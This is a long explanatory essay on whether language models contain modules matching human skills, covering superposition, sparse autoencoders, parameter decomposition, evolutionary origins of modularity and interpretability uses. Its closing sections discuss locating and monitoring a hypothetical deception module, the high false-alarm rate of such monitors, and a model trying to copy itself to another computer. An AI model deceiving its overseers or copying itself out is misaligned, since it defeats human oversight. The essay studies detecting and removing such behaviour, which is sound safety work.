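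The evidence that language models separate language from arithmetic is good, because two groups found this separation using different tasks, models and units. The evidence that they divide reasoning into formal, physical and social domains comes mainly from Han and colleagues' study. It is good for formal reasoning, fairly good for physical reasoning, and weak for social reasoning.

### Are the groups densely connected?

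None of these studies measured this. They provide evidence of functional modules and leave structural modules untested.

This is easy to miss because several of the studies describe networks, circuits and communities. Information does travel along the links in Hanna and colleagues' circuits, but the researchers chose those links for their effect on an answer and didn't compare the weight of connections inside a circuit with the weight of those leaving it.

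The groups that Han and colleagues found might not be structural modules. Neurons in the same feed-forward block have no direct connections to each other, and a neuron can influence later ones only through the residual stream, which every domain shares. The arithmetic neurons could therefore have related functions without being strongly connected. They could also be strongly connected across layers, but researchers would have to examine the weights to find out.

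## Are neurons the right parts to group?

Most of the studies so far sorted neurons, or larger units made of neurons, into groups. This works best if each neuron has one function, but many don't. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons in an image network that respond to several unrelated things, and called them polysemantic. One responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists usually call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

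Polysemantic neurons are a problem for the claim about modules because a neuron that helps to recognise both cats and cars doesn't fit wholly into a cat module or a car module. Spectral clustering still has to put it in one group, as does the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, who note that earlier searches for functional groups found sets of neurons that overlapped considerably. They treat assigning each neuron to a single module as a first step, after which a neuron's activity could show which other modules it takes part in.

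Such neurons seem to be the norm in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons there rarely correspond to a single clean property of the input, and offers the best-known explanation of why.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red or the presence of French text. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many neurons instead of its own neuron. We can picture each pattern as a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

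*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent three colours. Red is the pattern (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair of directions is 120 degrees apart, the widest spacing possible for three directions in a plane.

To read off a colour, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that colour's pattern and adds the results:

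| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference, caused by the colours sharing neurons. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them, so a single colour comes through perfectly. Two colours come through weakened but still recognisable. When all three are present, their patterns cancel out, so white looks the same as black.

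Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two neurons. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Most features of text are similarly rare. For example, few sentences are about both cricket and enzymes.

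Now suppose the three colours stand for three abilities and an engineer wants to remove blue. Switching off neuron 1 removes red but leaves green and blue with readings of 0.75. Switching off neuron 2 leaves red intact but makes green and blue identical. Switching off both removes everything, so no choice of neurons removes blue alone. She could instead subtract the part of the activity that points in blue's direction. That would remove blue and leave red and green with readings of 0.75 each. This is one reason many researchers now look for directions of activity, including directions for a model's character traits, rather than neurons.

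Superposition may also make networks less likely to form structural modules. If a layer splits into isolated blocks, each feature has to fit inside one block, which leaves far fewer almost perpendicular directions. Golechha and colleagues argue on related theoretical grounds that isolated groups leave a layer with room for far fewer features. They also suspect that whether their blocks specialized depended on whether the network's features were localized. If each chemistry feature was spread over a whole layer of Gemma, cutting the layer into four blocks could not have produced a block that specialized in chemistry.

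### The same network in different coordinates

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Two features can share two neurons simply because their directions don't line up with the neurons. This misalignment can cause every method that groups neurons to miss the modules in a perfectly modular network.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no activation function. Input 1 connects only to hidden neuron 1, which connects only to output 1. Input 2, hidden neuron 2 and output 2 form a second line, and all four weights are 1. If we group the neurons by line, no connection crosses between the groups, so the n-cut is 0. Q is 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

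We can now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation at the output:

- hidden 1 = 0.71 × input 1 − 0.71 × input 2
- hidden 2 = 0.71 × input 1 + 0.71 × input 2
- output 1 = 0.71 × hidden 1 + 0.71 × hidden 2
- output 2 = −0.71 × hidden 1 + 0.71 × hidden 2

For inputs of 3 and 5, the hidden activations are about −1.41 and 5.66, and the outputs are again 3 and 5. The two networks give the same outputs for every input. But the second has eight connections, all of size 0.71, and half of each group's connection weight now goes to the other group. The n-cut of the same grouping is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.0, and Q is 0. No other division into two groups has a lower n-cut, so a clustering algorithm would find no modules.

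Ablation doesn't reveal the modules in the rotated network either. In the original network, switching off hidden neuron 1 eliminates output 1 and leaves output 2 unchanged. In the rotated network, it turns both outputs into the average of the two inputs. A researcher who saw only the rotated network might conclude that it has neither structural nor functional modules, although it still computes two independent things.

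### When neurons are a natural choice

The trick works only if the hidden layer is linear. Suppose the hidden neurons turn negative sums into zero, as in many real networks, and the inputs are 0 and 1. The original network still outputs 0 and 1. In the rotated network, hidden neuron 1 has a sum of −0.71, which becomes 0, so both outputs become 0.5. The rotation now changes what the network computes, so the neurons are no longer just one arbitrary choice of coordinates.

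Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its design makes the neurons' axes special. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though superposition can still prevent it. The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis, and Han and colleagues found that these neurons differ between cognitive domains. The image classifiers that Filan and colleagues clustered also apply such functions to their hidden neurons.

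The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every block adds to, has no privileged basis. Rotating it and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it gives an equivalent model. A graph that treats each number in the stream as a point could therefore hide modules just as the rotated network does. It is safer to compare what one component adds to the stream with what a later one reads from it, because rotation doesn't change how well they match. *Transformer Connectomics* scored the connections between attention heads in roughly this way.

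The choice of coordinates greatly affects the size of the circuits found. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier studies that compared neurons with other units for finding circuits had used the values that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the block, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly.

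### Grouping features instead of neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover features from a larger network's activations. One half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The other half rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (number of features in use)

where λ sets how strongly the SAE avoids using many features at once. Each place on the list is a candidate feature with its own direction. In the colour example, a successful SAE would find red, green and blue, although there are only two neurons.

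In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether such features form larger groups. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, recorded which features were active in the same 256-token stretch, and used spectral clustering to group features that tended to occur together. They call these groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain.

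When the features were clustered into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short texts and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Features in the same lobe also tended to have similar directions, although the clustering used no information about direction. The agreement between lobes and directions was 954 standard deviations above chance on one test and 74 on another.

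These figures only rule out a random arrangement. Features for code might have similar directions because they have similar meanings. Li and colleagues also chose the number of lobes, and they grouped features by the documents in which they appeared, not by connection weights or effects. Nobody ablated a lobe to see which abilities the model would lose. The lobes are good evidence that features have larger-scale structure, but they resemble groups of related topics more than mental faculties.

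Even a single human category, such as spatial reasoning, may cover several fairly separate sets of features. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, a 2026 study of language models, trained SAEs on three families of spatial tasks and found that only 12–18% of the features overlapped between families.

SAEs also have drawbacks. A larger SAE often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the units to be grouped depend on the size researchers choose. A single concept may also need many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares this to the way many place cells in the hippocampus together represent an animal's location. SAEs lose information, too. When researchers replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.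 For the agreement task, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of SAE features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons, so they recommend trying neurons first.

### Splitting up the weights

SAEs describe a network's activations but not the weights that produce them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes APD as training a set of components that add up to the original network, while using only a few on each input.

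In APD, each component has as many numbers as the whole network, so storing a thousand components takes a thousand times as much memory as storing the network. The method is also very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) needs less memory because it uses much simpler parts, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, responds to one direction in the matrix's input and produces one direction in its output.

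The rotated network shows why this could help. The weights into its hidden layer are the sum of two such parts. One carries only input 1 to the two hidden neurons, with a weight of 0.71 to each, and the other carries only input 2, with weights of −0.71 and 0.71. When one input is zero, this division needs only one part, while a division by neurons still needs two. If that happens often, a method that looks for the fewest parts per input should find the two original lines.

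In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version, VPD, to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network predicts which subcomponents matter for each token. The model should give the same answer when any combination of the other subcomponents is fully or partly switched off. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations that a search algorithm picks to do as much damage as possible.

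The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Quadrupling the number of subcomponents available to the method hardly changed the number in use. This is reassuring, since SAE-like methods tend to find more features when they are allowed more.

Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of "to be". Those in the attention blocks usually spanned several heads. For example, one pair directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. This complicates studies that sort attention heads into communities, because a head may mix roles as much as a polysemantic neuron does.

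The decomposition is incomplete. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model performed only as well as the original had after roughly 8–12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that drastically changed the model's predictions when removed.

Researchers have so far learned little about large modules from parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster subcomponents that matter for the same tokens, but they rarely used it and didn't tune it carefully. It can't group parts that work together on different tokens, as the two halves of an attention operation often do. They also assume that the network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, which is a weak form of modularity, so the method is better suited to finding a network's modules than to testing whether it has any.

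### Training with very few connections

Another approach is to train a model that relies less on superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

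They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model's activations fixed at their averages. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

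The whole circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

But even this circuit isn't a structural module. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections, 32 of which aren't used for the task. Gao and colleagues also report that some concepts are still spread over several units that also do other things, especially in harder tasks. They measured the sizes of circuits for single tasks and did not test whether the circuits form larger groups.

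A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

The drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. They suggest doing the same for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. The approach is promising but preliminary, since they tried it on only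 two simple tasks.

### Can a group be selective when its neurons are not?

Polysemantic neurons don't rule out functional modules. Suppose a network has 51 functions, including arithmetic, and each function depends on 100 neurons. Each neuron serves three functions chosen at random, so no neuron is specific to arithmetic. But if we switch off all 100 arithmetic neurons, the damage to any other function is small, because the other functions those neurons serve are scattered and each loses only about four of its 100 neurons.

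This fits Han and colleagues' finding that ablating the top neurons for one task did far more damage within that task's domain than outside it. On a smaller scale, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, picked 23 influential neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups by their apparent roles. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activity of four of the other five groups also altered the answer in the expected way. The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can have recognisable roles, but these groups may have other roles too, because Arora and colleagues did not check what else the changes would affect.

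The reply supports the case for functional modules more than the case for structural ones. If each arithmetic neuron divides its connection weight equally among three functions, including arithmetic, about two thirds of that weight serves the other two. The arithmetic neurons would then look poorly separated from the rest of the network, even though ablating them removes arithmetic almost cleanly. So the groups in Filan and colleagues' networks may still have had functions of their own, even though in many of those networks most of the average group's connection weight went to neurons outside the group.

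The calculation also depends on each neuron having few other functions. If each arithmetic neuron served 20 other functions instead of two, removing them would take about 40 of the 100 neurons from every other function. The overlap is also unlikely to be random, since neurons that help a model deceive may often help it work out what someone believes. If half of the neurons for reasoning about beliefs were also deception neurons, removing the deception neurons would remove that half, even if it barely affected arithmetic.

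## Will more advanced AI have modules that match the skills people care about?

Ngo's argument is about advanced AI, but researchers can only examine networks that already exist. How well their results apply to advanced AI depends on why modules form. If modules form because networks have too few neurons, networks may become less modular as they grow. But if the tasks themselves require modules, any network that learns those tasks should have them.

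### Why would a network become modular?

Biologists have studied this question with simulated evolution, in which a computer makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that best meet a goal. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a constant goal usually produces networks that aren't modular. Even a network that starts out modular soon becomes less modular, because adding connections between its modules improves its performance.

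In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modules do evolve if the goal keeps changing, provided that successive goals combine the same sub-problems in different ways. Suppose a network has to detect whether both halves of an image contain an object, and some generations later, whether either half does. Recognising the objects is useful for both goals, and only the last step changes. A network with a module for each half can adapt by altering a few connections, while a tangled one has to change much more. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and used it to suggest why evolution is so much faster when goals change like this.

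Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, which fits the theory that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share the same sub-problems. But Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough to produce modules. The theory applies only loosely to language models. Different texts do combine the same sub-problems, such as grammar and arithmetic, but training usually mixes many kinds of text at every step, so the overall goal stays the same.

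Clune and colleagues tested a different explanation, that networks become modular because connections are costly. They used the task with two halves, on an image of eight pixels, and kept the goal constant for 25,000 generations. In one version, evolution selected networks only for accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections:

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and low connection cost |
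|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the two halves of the image fed different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

Simply counting the connections, and ignoring their length, gave similar results. This matters for artificial networks, whose connections have no length.

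Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks that solved the task perfectly at every level of modularity, so the task did not require modules, but the networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Adding a connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task that needs information from the whole image at once (whether any four pixels are on). A connection cost can therefore create structural modules even when a task has no separate sub-problems.

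Ordinary training has no close equivalent of this pressure against extra connections. A connection in a fully connected layer exists whether or not the network needs it. Engineers can penalise large weights, but Filan and colleagues' networks trained with one such penalty were less clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves.

Han and colleagues propose a third explanation, which is that tasks can interfere with each other during both processing and learning. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require working out who could have committed the murder, why they would have done it, and whether the bullet could have come through the window. If a network used the same neurons for all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. Learning could suffer too. Suppose a weight of 0.5 affects both arithmetic and grammar. Correcting an arithmetic error might require raising it to 0.6, and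 correcting a grammatical error might require lowering it to 0.4. Each correction would undo the other, but a network with separate neurons for each skill could make both.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a similar pressure on genes. One set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body, and modules let a new pattern evolve without disturbing the old ones. A language model is in much the same position because one set of weights has to handle every kind of text.

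Han and colleagues suggest that interference may be enough to produce modules, even without pressure to save energy. But they didn't vary the amount of interference, so they haven't shown that it causes modules to form. If interference is the cause, networks should separate tasks that interfere with each other and share neurons between tasks that help each other, and those divisions need not match human categories.

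Physical layout may also produce modules in brains. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a mathematical model in which the properties of neurons vary smoothly across the brain while nearby neurons compete. Together, the smooth variation and local competition produce groups of neurons with sharp boundaries, which could explain how the cells that map an animal's surroundings form modules. The model can't easily explain modules in a transformer, whose neurons have no physical neighbours.

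### Networks that divide without being told to

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) used image networks to study why the brain has a separate system for faces. A network trained to recognise both faces and objects divided into two parts, one for each, although nobody had built anything specific to faces into it. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps used general visual machinery and the final ones used components dedicated to faces, as in the brain.

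Nancy Kanwisher, who took part in the study, concluded that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiment shows that training can find such a solution, but not that it is the only good one. Clune and colleagues' task could be solved perfectly with or without modules. Dobs and colleagues also chose the two tasks themselves, so their experiment could not have found a useful division that nobody had thought of.

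In a 2019 study that Han and colleagues cite, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on a wider range of tasks. The 20 tasks were based on experiments with animals and included remembering a direction, comparing two signals, and responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus. The researchers grouped the neurons of one network by how much their activity varied during each task, and found about 15 groups. These groups tended to match processes that several tasks shared, rather than individual tasks. For instance, one group took part both in comparing signals and in remembering the first signal until the second arrived.

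In two of the tasks, the network received two kinds of signal, like sight and sound for an animal, and had to decide using one and ignore the other. Ablating one group of neurons made the network fail when it had to use the first kind, and ablating a second group did the same for the second kind. Ablating a third group impaired all the decision tasks.

Each of the first two groups excited itself and strongly inhibited the other. Filan and colleagues' graph doesn't record whether a connection excites or inhibits, so this inhibition would appear in it as a strong link between the groups. By that measure the two groups might not be structural modules, even though they are clearly functional ones.

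Yang's team also trained 256 networks with different designs to see what the grouping depended on. The number of groups ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers their method allowed. The function that turns a neuron's sum into its activation mattered most. Over 80% of networks whose functions have no upper limit had more than five groups, while about 80% of those whose functions level off had only two, and nobody knew why. Penalties on weights and activity, which resemble biological pressures to limit connections and energy use, made much less difference. Transformers generally use functions without an upper limit, so this result is mildly encouraging for Ngo, if it holds in much larger networks.

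The results also depended on whether networks learned all their tasks together, as those described so far did, or one after another. In networks that learned tasks one after another, with a method that protected the weights most important to earlier tasks, most neurons involved in the two decision tasks served both. Recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks showed a comparable mixture. A network can evidently avoid overwriting old skills without giving each new one its own neurons. Developers also train language models in stages, but usually without this kind of protection, so a division that forms in the first stage may not survive the later ones.

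### Skills that depend on other skills

A complex skill may build on simpler ones, which makes it harder to tell where one module ends and another begins. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this with small networks that received strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple problems, the network had to determine whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of ones. In the composite problem, it had to do the same for all 16 digits together.

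None of 40 networks trained only on the composite problem had learned it after two billion examples. When training also included the simple problems, 27 of 40 networks learned it within the same total, although only a fifth of their examples were composite. The composite problem is very hard to learn from scratch because changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer. But a network that can already do the simple problems only has to combine four results. If the sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the results are odd, even, odd and even, so the total is even.

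Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived, and they note that some narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training. But if language models acquire advanced skills in a similar way, a module for an advanced skill would not contain everything the skill needs, because the skill would partly depend on simpler skills that other abilities also use.

This kind of hierarchy is compatible with modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that penalizing connections led simulated evolution to arrange modules in a hierarchy. Without the penalty, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

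Michaud and colleagues first trained their networks without such a penalty, and the networks were densely connected without obvious structure. In one experiment, each network learned two families of problems that used different digits. The researchers then pruned as many neurons as they could without losing the network's ability on the first family's composite problem, starting with the neurons that mattered least to it. A little retraining still often restored some ability on the second family's composite problem. The extent to which the two families shared neurons varied greatly between networks that differed only in their width or random starting weights. A division found in one network may therefore not reappear in the next, although Han and colleagues found a fairly consistent pattern of overlap between tasks in six language models.

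The researchers separated the skills more cleanly by training the network further on the first composite problem while minimising

error + λ × (sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. The penalty tends to push all the weights of an unneeded neuron to zero together, so whole neurons drop out. After this, the researchers could prune the network further, and retraining no longer brought back the second family's composite problem.

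They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. They removed either the neurons that seemed least important for Python or random neurons. After moderate retraining, both versions predicted Python about equally well. The model didn't seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons, or at least not one this method could identify.

That is only weak evidence against functional modules. Michaud and colleagues used a simple pruning method and did not test what else the pruned models could do. Retraining may also have masked differences that existed before it. Python files are a mixed domain, since they contain English comments as well as code. Han and colleagues measured damage without retraining, in models at least 20 times as large, so both results can be right.

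### What might change as models improve?

The best reason to expect human-like modules in future models is that similar problems may lead different systems to similar solutions. Han and colleagues compare the division of abilities in brains and language models to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. They argue that some features of the brain are optional. A few people process language mainly on the right side of the brain with no apparent disadvantage, and children who lose a whole hemisphere early in life can develop almost normally. But virtually every typical brain has the same broad division into networks.

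The analogy with wings overstates how independent language models are of human brains. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but language models learn from text that people wrote. If human brains treat physics and social life differently, human writing probably reflects that division, and a model could learn it from the text. A system that learned mainly by trial and error, with little human text, would be a better test of whether the division arises independently.

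Modules may also emerge as models become more capable. Han and colleagues found the finer division among kinds of reasoning in the capable models but not in GPT-2. Among the capable models, size made no consistent difference. In the Mistral models, tasks in the same domain shared 3.5 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains at 24 billion parameters, and 4.3 times as many at 123 billion. In the Qwen models, the ratio fell from 4.8 at 32 billion to 4.1 at 72 billion. A model may need some minimum ability before the division appears, but there is no sign that the division keeps getting sharper after that.

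The match between modules and skills could even weaken. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks, modules specialized mainly when resources were scarce, and a larger network has more resources. More neurons should also reduce interference, because two skills are less likely to use the same ones. But developers usually give larger models more to learn, so neurons may remain scarce.

General machinery may also turn out to be more useful than specialized parts. Michaud and colleagues ask whether a model's wide range of abilities comes from many task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. If there are many circuits, people could in principle extract the ones for a particular domain, but with a single algorithm there may be little to separate. The human brain seems to use both kinds of machinery, with its specialized language network and its general multiple demand network. An advanced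 model might keep language fairly separate but use the same machinery for physics, mathematics and reasoning about people.

Even if future models are modular, their modules may not match human categories. Han and colleagues chose the four domains themselves, and their method needs questions with known answers. An AI system that surpasses people at designing proteins or proving theorems might rely on skills that nobody has named, so nobody would know which questions to ask to find them. Researchers could still find an unfamiliar module first and work out its role afterwards. Neuroscientists recognised the multiple demand network, which has no everyday name, by its pattern of activity.

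The models studied at the level of neurons are well behind the best models of late 2026. Han and colleagues' six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model, the kind that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers looked at neurons only at the last step before a short answer, and that method would miss most of what a reasoning model does. A model that writes out its reasoning can deal with the suspects in one sentence and the bullet in the next, so it may have less need to keep different kinds of reasoning apart. Different kinds of reasoning would still interfere with each other during learning, because every step would use the same weights.

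### Domains and traits

Language, arithmetic and intuitive physics are domains, each with its own subject matter and rules, and researchers can write questions that mostly test one of them. Deception and goal-directed agency are better described as traits, or ways a system uses its abilities. A model that calls an unsafe bridge safe may be lying or mistaken, and it uses physics and language in both cases.

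Good evidence of modules for domains would therefore be only weak evidence of modules for traits. In some of the social tasks that Han and colleagues used, a model has to infer a person's goals from her behaviour, or judge whether one person is helping or coercing another. A model can make these judgements without pursuing goals or coercing anyone.

The experiments on simulated evolution suggest that a trait might instead lie in the connections between modules. In the task with two halves, the modules recognised objects, and the way the network combined their results determined whether it required objects in "both" halves or "either". Evolution could typically switch the network from "both" to "either" in three generations. Deception might similarly consist mostly of a few connections between modules that honest conversation also uses.

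But neurons can also specialize in a way of using information. Yang and colleagues found a group that specialized in tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. These tasks shared a rule rather than a subject, and saying the opposite of what one believes might be a similar rule. The parallel is loose, because Yang's network received an explicit signal for which task to do, and three of its 20 tasks used the rule. A language model seems most likely to develop a comparable group if its training rewards deception often and in many different situations. Even then, it might develop a separate group for each situation, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did for each sum.

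A shared module is more plausible for agency. Developers train models to carry out long tasks, and nearly all of these require keeping track of a goal, making plans and noticing mistakes. A model could well use the same neurons for these skills in every task. Finding those neurons would show where the model plans, but not whether its goal is harmful, because they might be active both when it books a flight and when it tries to copy itself to another computer.

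## What would matching modules let interpretability do?

If a network's modules matched the skills people care about, researchers could study the network one part at a time, monitor a particular part, or remove it. Studying parts separately works only if they have little influence on one another. Monitoring requires neurons whose activity reliably accompanies a behaviour. Removal requires neurons or weights that the behaviour depends on and that other abilities do not depend on. Of these uses, only studying parts separately depends much on how the network is connected.

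### Studying one part at a time

Suppose a network has 20 neurons, each either on or off, so it has about a million possible states. If the neurons form two groups of ten that never interact, an analyst can examine each group's 1,024 states separately, for a total of 2,048. If each group also receives one yes-or-no signal from the other, she has to examine its states under both values of the signal, for a total of 4,096 cases. With ten such signals in each direction, there are about two million cases, so dividing the network no longer reduces her work.

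Golechha and colleagues penalised connections between groups because people can interpret modules in isolation only if the modules interact very little. Modules in ordinary networks interact much more than that, but training can sometimes separate them without hurting performance. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (which wraps round, like the hours on a clock) perfectly, even though the penalty had completely separated the groups in every component. In the image networks, the penalty also made circuits smaller.

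This use relies on structural modules more than the other uses do. Even here, connection weight is only a rough guide to how much information passes between the parts, as Béna and Goodman found in their digit networks.

An isolated module still needs explaining. He and colleagues borrow a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three questions about any system that processes information. For a cash register, they are:

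- What does it compute? It adds up prices.
- By what steps? It might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. With decimals, it adds the last digits first and carries.
- In what physical parts? It might use gears or a silicon chip.

Someone who finds the chip inside the register has answered part of the last question, but she doesn't yet know which numerals the chip uses. If she had never seen a shop, she might not realise that it was adding. Similarly, researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

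Finding a deception module would similarly leave open how the model represents the truth, how it represents the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two to produce an answer. He and colleagues think that interpretability researchers have concentrated on the physical parts and neglected what the system is computing. That matters even to a researcher who only wants to delete the module. She needs examples of deception to find it, so she has to decide whether a model is deceiving anyone when it repeats a common error or plays a liar in a story. If she wrongly counts the story as deception, she may find a module for fiction instead.

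### Watching a module at work

Ngo thought a fairly crude monitor might be enough to show that a deception module was active. For this purpose, it wouldn't matter whether the module's neurons were densely connected or scattered across many layers.

The rarer the behaviour, the more accurate such a monitor needs to be. Suppose a deception module is active in 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. It could still be useful for deciding which answers to examine more closely, but not for blocking answers automatically.

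There is little evidence for this use. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version of this use. If gradient routing has confined a dangerous ability to a known part of the network, strong activity there could show that the model is using that ability, and the developer could then check whether the user has permission.

One of their experiments shows that a location can be very small. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, when the word to predict was "California", let the learning signal in the middle layers pass through only one number in the residual stream. After training, they could make the model write about California by increasing that number. But the words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. An alarm attached to that number would probably go off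 for Oregon too, and a deception alarm might likewise respond to bluffing in poker or to surprise parties.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Ngo's method for pruning a module was to locate it, set its weights to zero, and retrain the network to recover whatever else it had lost. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) carried out the first two steps in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They targeted the generation of harmful answers that developers want to prevent, such as malware or instructions for hurting people.

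They collected harmful answers from a version of each model that could no longer refuse, then gave every weight a score:

score = w × g

Here w is the weight, and g is how fast the model's error in predicting the harmful answer rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero should change the error by about −w × g. For a weight of 0.5 with a g of −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight should raise the error by about 0.1, which means the weight helps the model write the harmful answer. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

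They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or between 40,000 and 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. A classifier then scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful and useful):

| Model | Harmfulness before pruning, with refusals disabled | Fall after pruning | Harmless financial questions refused, before and after | Apologies in financial answers after pruning |
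|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82% | 2.3%, 70.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95% | 0%, 1.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 91% | 0%, 0.5% | 45.9% |

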